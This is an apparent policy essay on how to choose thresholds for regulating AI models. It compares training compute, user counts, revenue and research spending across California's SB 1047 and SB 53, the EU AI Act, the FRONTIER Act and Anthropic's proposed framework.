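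Some changes matter even if a model's test score stays the same. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and a new harness or a connection to laboratory equipment can let it do more with the same abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends new reviews after major changes such as releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. A regulator could add new tools and new kinds of data to that list, since a developer knows about both without running a test.

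Models that anyone can download are the hardest to keep track of. Thousands of people may modify one, and most of them couldn't afford even €20,000. SB 53 seems to exempt them, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A student who fine-tunes a huge downloaded model wouldn't qualify. That is reasonable for the student, but it means the original developer should test, before publishing the parameters, how much a modest amount of extra training improves the model and how easily it removes the safeguards.

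An exemption should also end when the model changes enough. If B's developer persuaded the Commission that the model was harmless at a score of 120, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score to 155, the original argument would no longer apply. The Commission could limit the exemption to the version its evaluators tested and require a new notification once the score rose by an agreed amount.

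## Pairing compute with user counts or company size

A regulator who wants to find the companion chatbot with 8 million users has to count users, because neither training compute nor a capability test would flag it.

Training compute and user counts complement each other. Developers know how much compute they used before they release a model, early enough to take precautions against theft and misuse. Most users arrive after release, when the harms from wrong answers, bias and dependence begin to add up.

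Suppose a regulator selects every model that exceeds either 10^25 FLOP or 10 million monthly users. In the earlier example of 2,000 models a year, 200 exceed the compute threshold. If 30 exceed the user threshold and 20 of those also exceed the compute threshold, the user threshold adds only ten models.

### A rule in stages

The duties should depend on which threshold a model has crossed:

| | Up to 10 million monthly users | More than 10 million monthly users |
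|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the regulator before training, secure the parameters, test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents | The same duties, plus a study of harm to users and a plan for outages that would hit many businesses at once |
| Up to 10^25 FLOP | Publish basic documents | Study harm to users, handle complaints, report serious incidents, warn business customers before major changes |

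Requiring the owner of the companion chatbot to guard its parameters as a frontier developer does would waste money, because a thief could probably download an equally good model for free. Conversely, a developer whose powerful model has only 40 outside testers has little reason to study whether those testers are becoming emotionally dependent on it.

Before training, the regulator looks only at compute. Before release, it asks where the developer plans to use the model. If the model is going into a service that already has 30 million users, the duties towards users begin at launch. Otherwise they begin a few months after the user count crosses the threshold.

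A company might launch a companion app on a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and have to provide only basic documents. If the app has more than 10 million users a year later, the company has to study how the app affects them. If it then plans to train a replacement model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it must also notify the regulator before training starts.

The rule can still miss an efficient model that excels at hacking if it has few users. It can also miss harm spread over many small services. Fifty companion apps with 200,000 users each have up to 10 million users in total, but none comes near the threshold, even if all fifty run on the same downloaded model.

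### Reach in the EU's AI Act

Annex XIII of the AI Act includes reach among its designation criteria. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The annex lists the number of registered end users as a separate criterion but sets no threshold for it.

Because the criterion uses the phrase "made available", a company with 12,000 European business accounts could arguably meet it on the day it offers them a new model, even if only 50 of them ever try it. The company knows how many accounts it has before the release, so this figure is available earlier than most user counts. The threshold is also low for a popular service. OpenAI has 9 million paid business accounts worldwide, and it would have enough if only one in 900 belonged to a European business.

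Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category, because the presumption concerns only one of the criteria. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, and the word "or" suggests that reach could be enough. But the Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model poses no such risk. The recitals call for an overall assessment of the criteria. A designation based on user numbers alone would therefore be easier to challenge than one that also cited strong test results.

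Designation would also bring the same duties as crossing the compute threshold, including protecting the model against theft. These duties suit a capable model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP better than they suit the companion chatbot.

### How American states use company size

American legislators have mostly paired compute with cost or revenue rather than user counts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, observes that US bills often combine a high compute threshold with one of these financial conditions.

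These are the main state laws and bills:

| Law | Compute threshold | Money condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training; risk assessment before release; yearly outside audits; incident reports within 72 hours |
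| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later training | None for the basic duties; yearly revenue above $500 million for the rest | All frontier developers: a short transparency report at release and incident reports, usually within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
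| Illinois' SB 315 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |

The entries for New York and Illinois follow the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a federal draft with the state laws and finds that their definitions largely align. Illinois' governor had not yet signed SB 315 when the comparison was published.

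SB 1047 set its financial condition at a model cost of $100 million, regardless of who built the model. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost. If the price of computation then halved in two years, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. The effective compute threshold would therefore have risen while better algorithms were making each operation more productive.

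According to the text in AGORA, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027. But lowering the threshold would have brought few additional newly trained models under the bill, because a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to train to be covered.

SB 53 instead uses the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, but only to decide which duties apply. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report critical incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

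The revenue condition was added late. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to the committee, legislators had raised it to $500 million by September to address opponents' concerns.

### Conditions that narrow and conditions that widen

Adding a revenue requirement to a compute threshold shortens the list of models, while accepting a user threshold as an alternative to compute lengthens it. If 120 of the 200 models above 10^25 FLOP came from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, requiring both that compute and that revenue would leave 120 models. Accepting models that meet either the compute or the user threshold would give 210, as before.

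A legislature can reasonably add both a revenue condition and a user threshold to a compute threshold, because the revenue condition spares companies that can't afford the duties and the user threshold covers harms that compute doesn't indicate. For example, the duty to hire an outside auditor could apply to large companies above the compute threshold, and the duty to study harm to users could apply to any service with 10 million users. Adding only a revenue condition to a compute threshold would not cover the companion chatbot.

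An American draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly active users in the United States, averaged over twelve months. It counts similar products and those of affiliated companies together, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting one chatbot into several apps. But it counts only people who make an authenticated connection to the system, which seems to leave out anyone who uses a chatbot without logging in.

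### A start-up with no revenue

Revenue is easier to audit than reach, but a company can have many users and no revenue. Suppose a start-up with no revenue has raised $3 billion and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it as a free chatbot that 30 million people use.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft from June that, like SB 53, defines large developers by revenue above $500 million. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from July, defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

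| Rule | What the start-up would owe |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | All the duties, since the training would cost about $140 million |
| SB 53 | A short transparency report and incident reports |
| June 2026 House draft | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and incident reports, but no safety framework or yearly audit |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | All the duties, because of its research spending |

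*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, objected that under the June draft a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations. The post credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing this, but the Act does so only partly. It requires some reporting from every developer above 10^26 operations, but the framework and audit apply only to large developers. Because a large developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, a company without revenue avoids the framework and audit however much it spends.

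The FRONTIER Act's third category has thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and the post estimates that it would include about five companies. A licensed outside organisation would also have to assess these companies on a continuing basis.

Revenue is a poor stand-in for reach because it depends on prices. A company that charges 200 banks $3 million each has $600 million in revenue, while a start-up with 30 million free users earns nothing from them. Even at OpenAI, more than nine in ten weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026 were not paying subscribers. A revenue test can also take effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned its first $500 million between March and December 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028.

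Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford the duties. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a company with $20 million in sales, but only a thousandth for one with $5 billion. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues for revenue on behalf of small developers. *What Counts as an AI Startup*, also from the venture capital firm, argues that compute and training cost fail to separate start-ups from larger companies. a16z has an interest in lighter rules for the start-ups it invests in. Its argument is strongest against a threshold of 10^25 operations, since a run of that size costs only about $7 million. But revenue is a poor guide to whether a company's model is dangerous.

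### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would fall under the rules if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

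Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of control. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The start-up with no revenue would be covered only because of the spending alternative. If it spent $300 million a year instead of $1.2 billion, Anthropic's framework would exempt it too, even though its model would be just as capable.

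The argument over start-ups began in October 2026, when a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded on X the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

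Sacks made a similar argument on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the legislative proposal described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases him as saying the threshold is about 100 times lower than the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Smaller developers would then face costs that richer companies could absorb more easily.

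McCandlish's disclosure a few days later suggests that the hundredfold gap is an overestimate. If he is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and raising the threshold to 10^26 to satisfy Sacks would exclude those models.

The usual answer to Sacks is that the size condition exempts small companies. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, quotes the condition and says the rules would hardly affect "mom-and-pop" developers. Amodei had made a more general defence in August, before the draft leaked. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain level of revenue or spending.

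This answer is largely right for the June framework. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Cheaper computation wouldn't change that, because the exemption depends on dollar amounts rather than the number of operations, and the revenue threshold rises with inflation.

But part of Sacks's objection still holds. A company with $600 million in AI revenue could be far behind the frontier, yet a single training run costing about $7 million would subject it to the same duties as OpenAI. The compute condition would exclude very few companies of that size, and successful young companies may reach $500 million in revenue within a few years. The framework recommends a yearly review by a government agency, which could correct this.

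The answer for the leaked bill depends on whether the draft kept the size condition, which it probably did. CNA reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, calling the bill a translation of those ideas into legislative language.

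But the bill doesn't follow the framework everywhere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, called the bill weaker than the framework in comments that thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the size condition to the framework but doesn't say that the bill contains it. If the drafters left the condition out, Sacks would be right that the bill reaches start-ups.

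Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised changes under pressure from people who thought the bill too weak. Cimino listed four main criticisms: its effect on state laws, the difficulty of blocking a model, the level of harm that would justify blocking one, and whether the bill adequately considered the summer's incidents. The compute threshold wasn't among them, so the revision may leave it at 10^25.

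### Regulating companies instead of models

A legislature could instead drop the compute threshold and regulate every large AI company as a whole. Much of what a regulator cares about applies to the company rather than to one model. The same guards, computer systems and staff protect all its models, and a whistleblower may know about problems that affect several of them. A company's total AI spending is also known before a particular training run, and an accountant can check it without access to chip logs.

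Covering whole companies would close a gap in SB 53. The law requires frontier developers to report critical incidents that involve a frontier model, but only encourages them to report those involving their other general-purpose models. A company with one model above 10^26 operations and ten below it could legally leave incidents with any of the ten unreported. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem, because a covered developer's risk reports would have to discuss all the models it offers to outsiders.

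Spending is a better measure of company size than revenue here, because a company spends money on a model before it earns any from it. However, the FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending. A company that already had enough revenue and had spent $980 million over three years could therefore cross the $1 billion threshold by hiring more safety testers. Leaving those costs out would remove this disincentive to spend on safety, though companies might then label ordinary engineering as security.

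The main objection to regulating by company is that a small company can build a dangerous model. It may have a better algorithm, train on a stronger model's answers, or modify a model it has downloaded. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The bill's July 2025 version would have required the Attorney General to alert the legislature if that happened, but the Attorney General couldn't have extended the rules to those companies without a new law.

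The FRONTIER Act would be even harder to adapt. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official must take better algorithms into account, even though these are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

A legislature could limit the danger from small companies by applying the size condition only to the most expensive duties. Every developer above a compute floor would notify the regulator and run the €20,000 set of benchmarks, but only large companies would pay for yearly audits. A small company whose model did alarmingly well on the benchmarks would also have to secure the model, perhaps with public money if it couldn't afford to.
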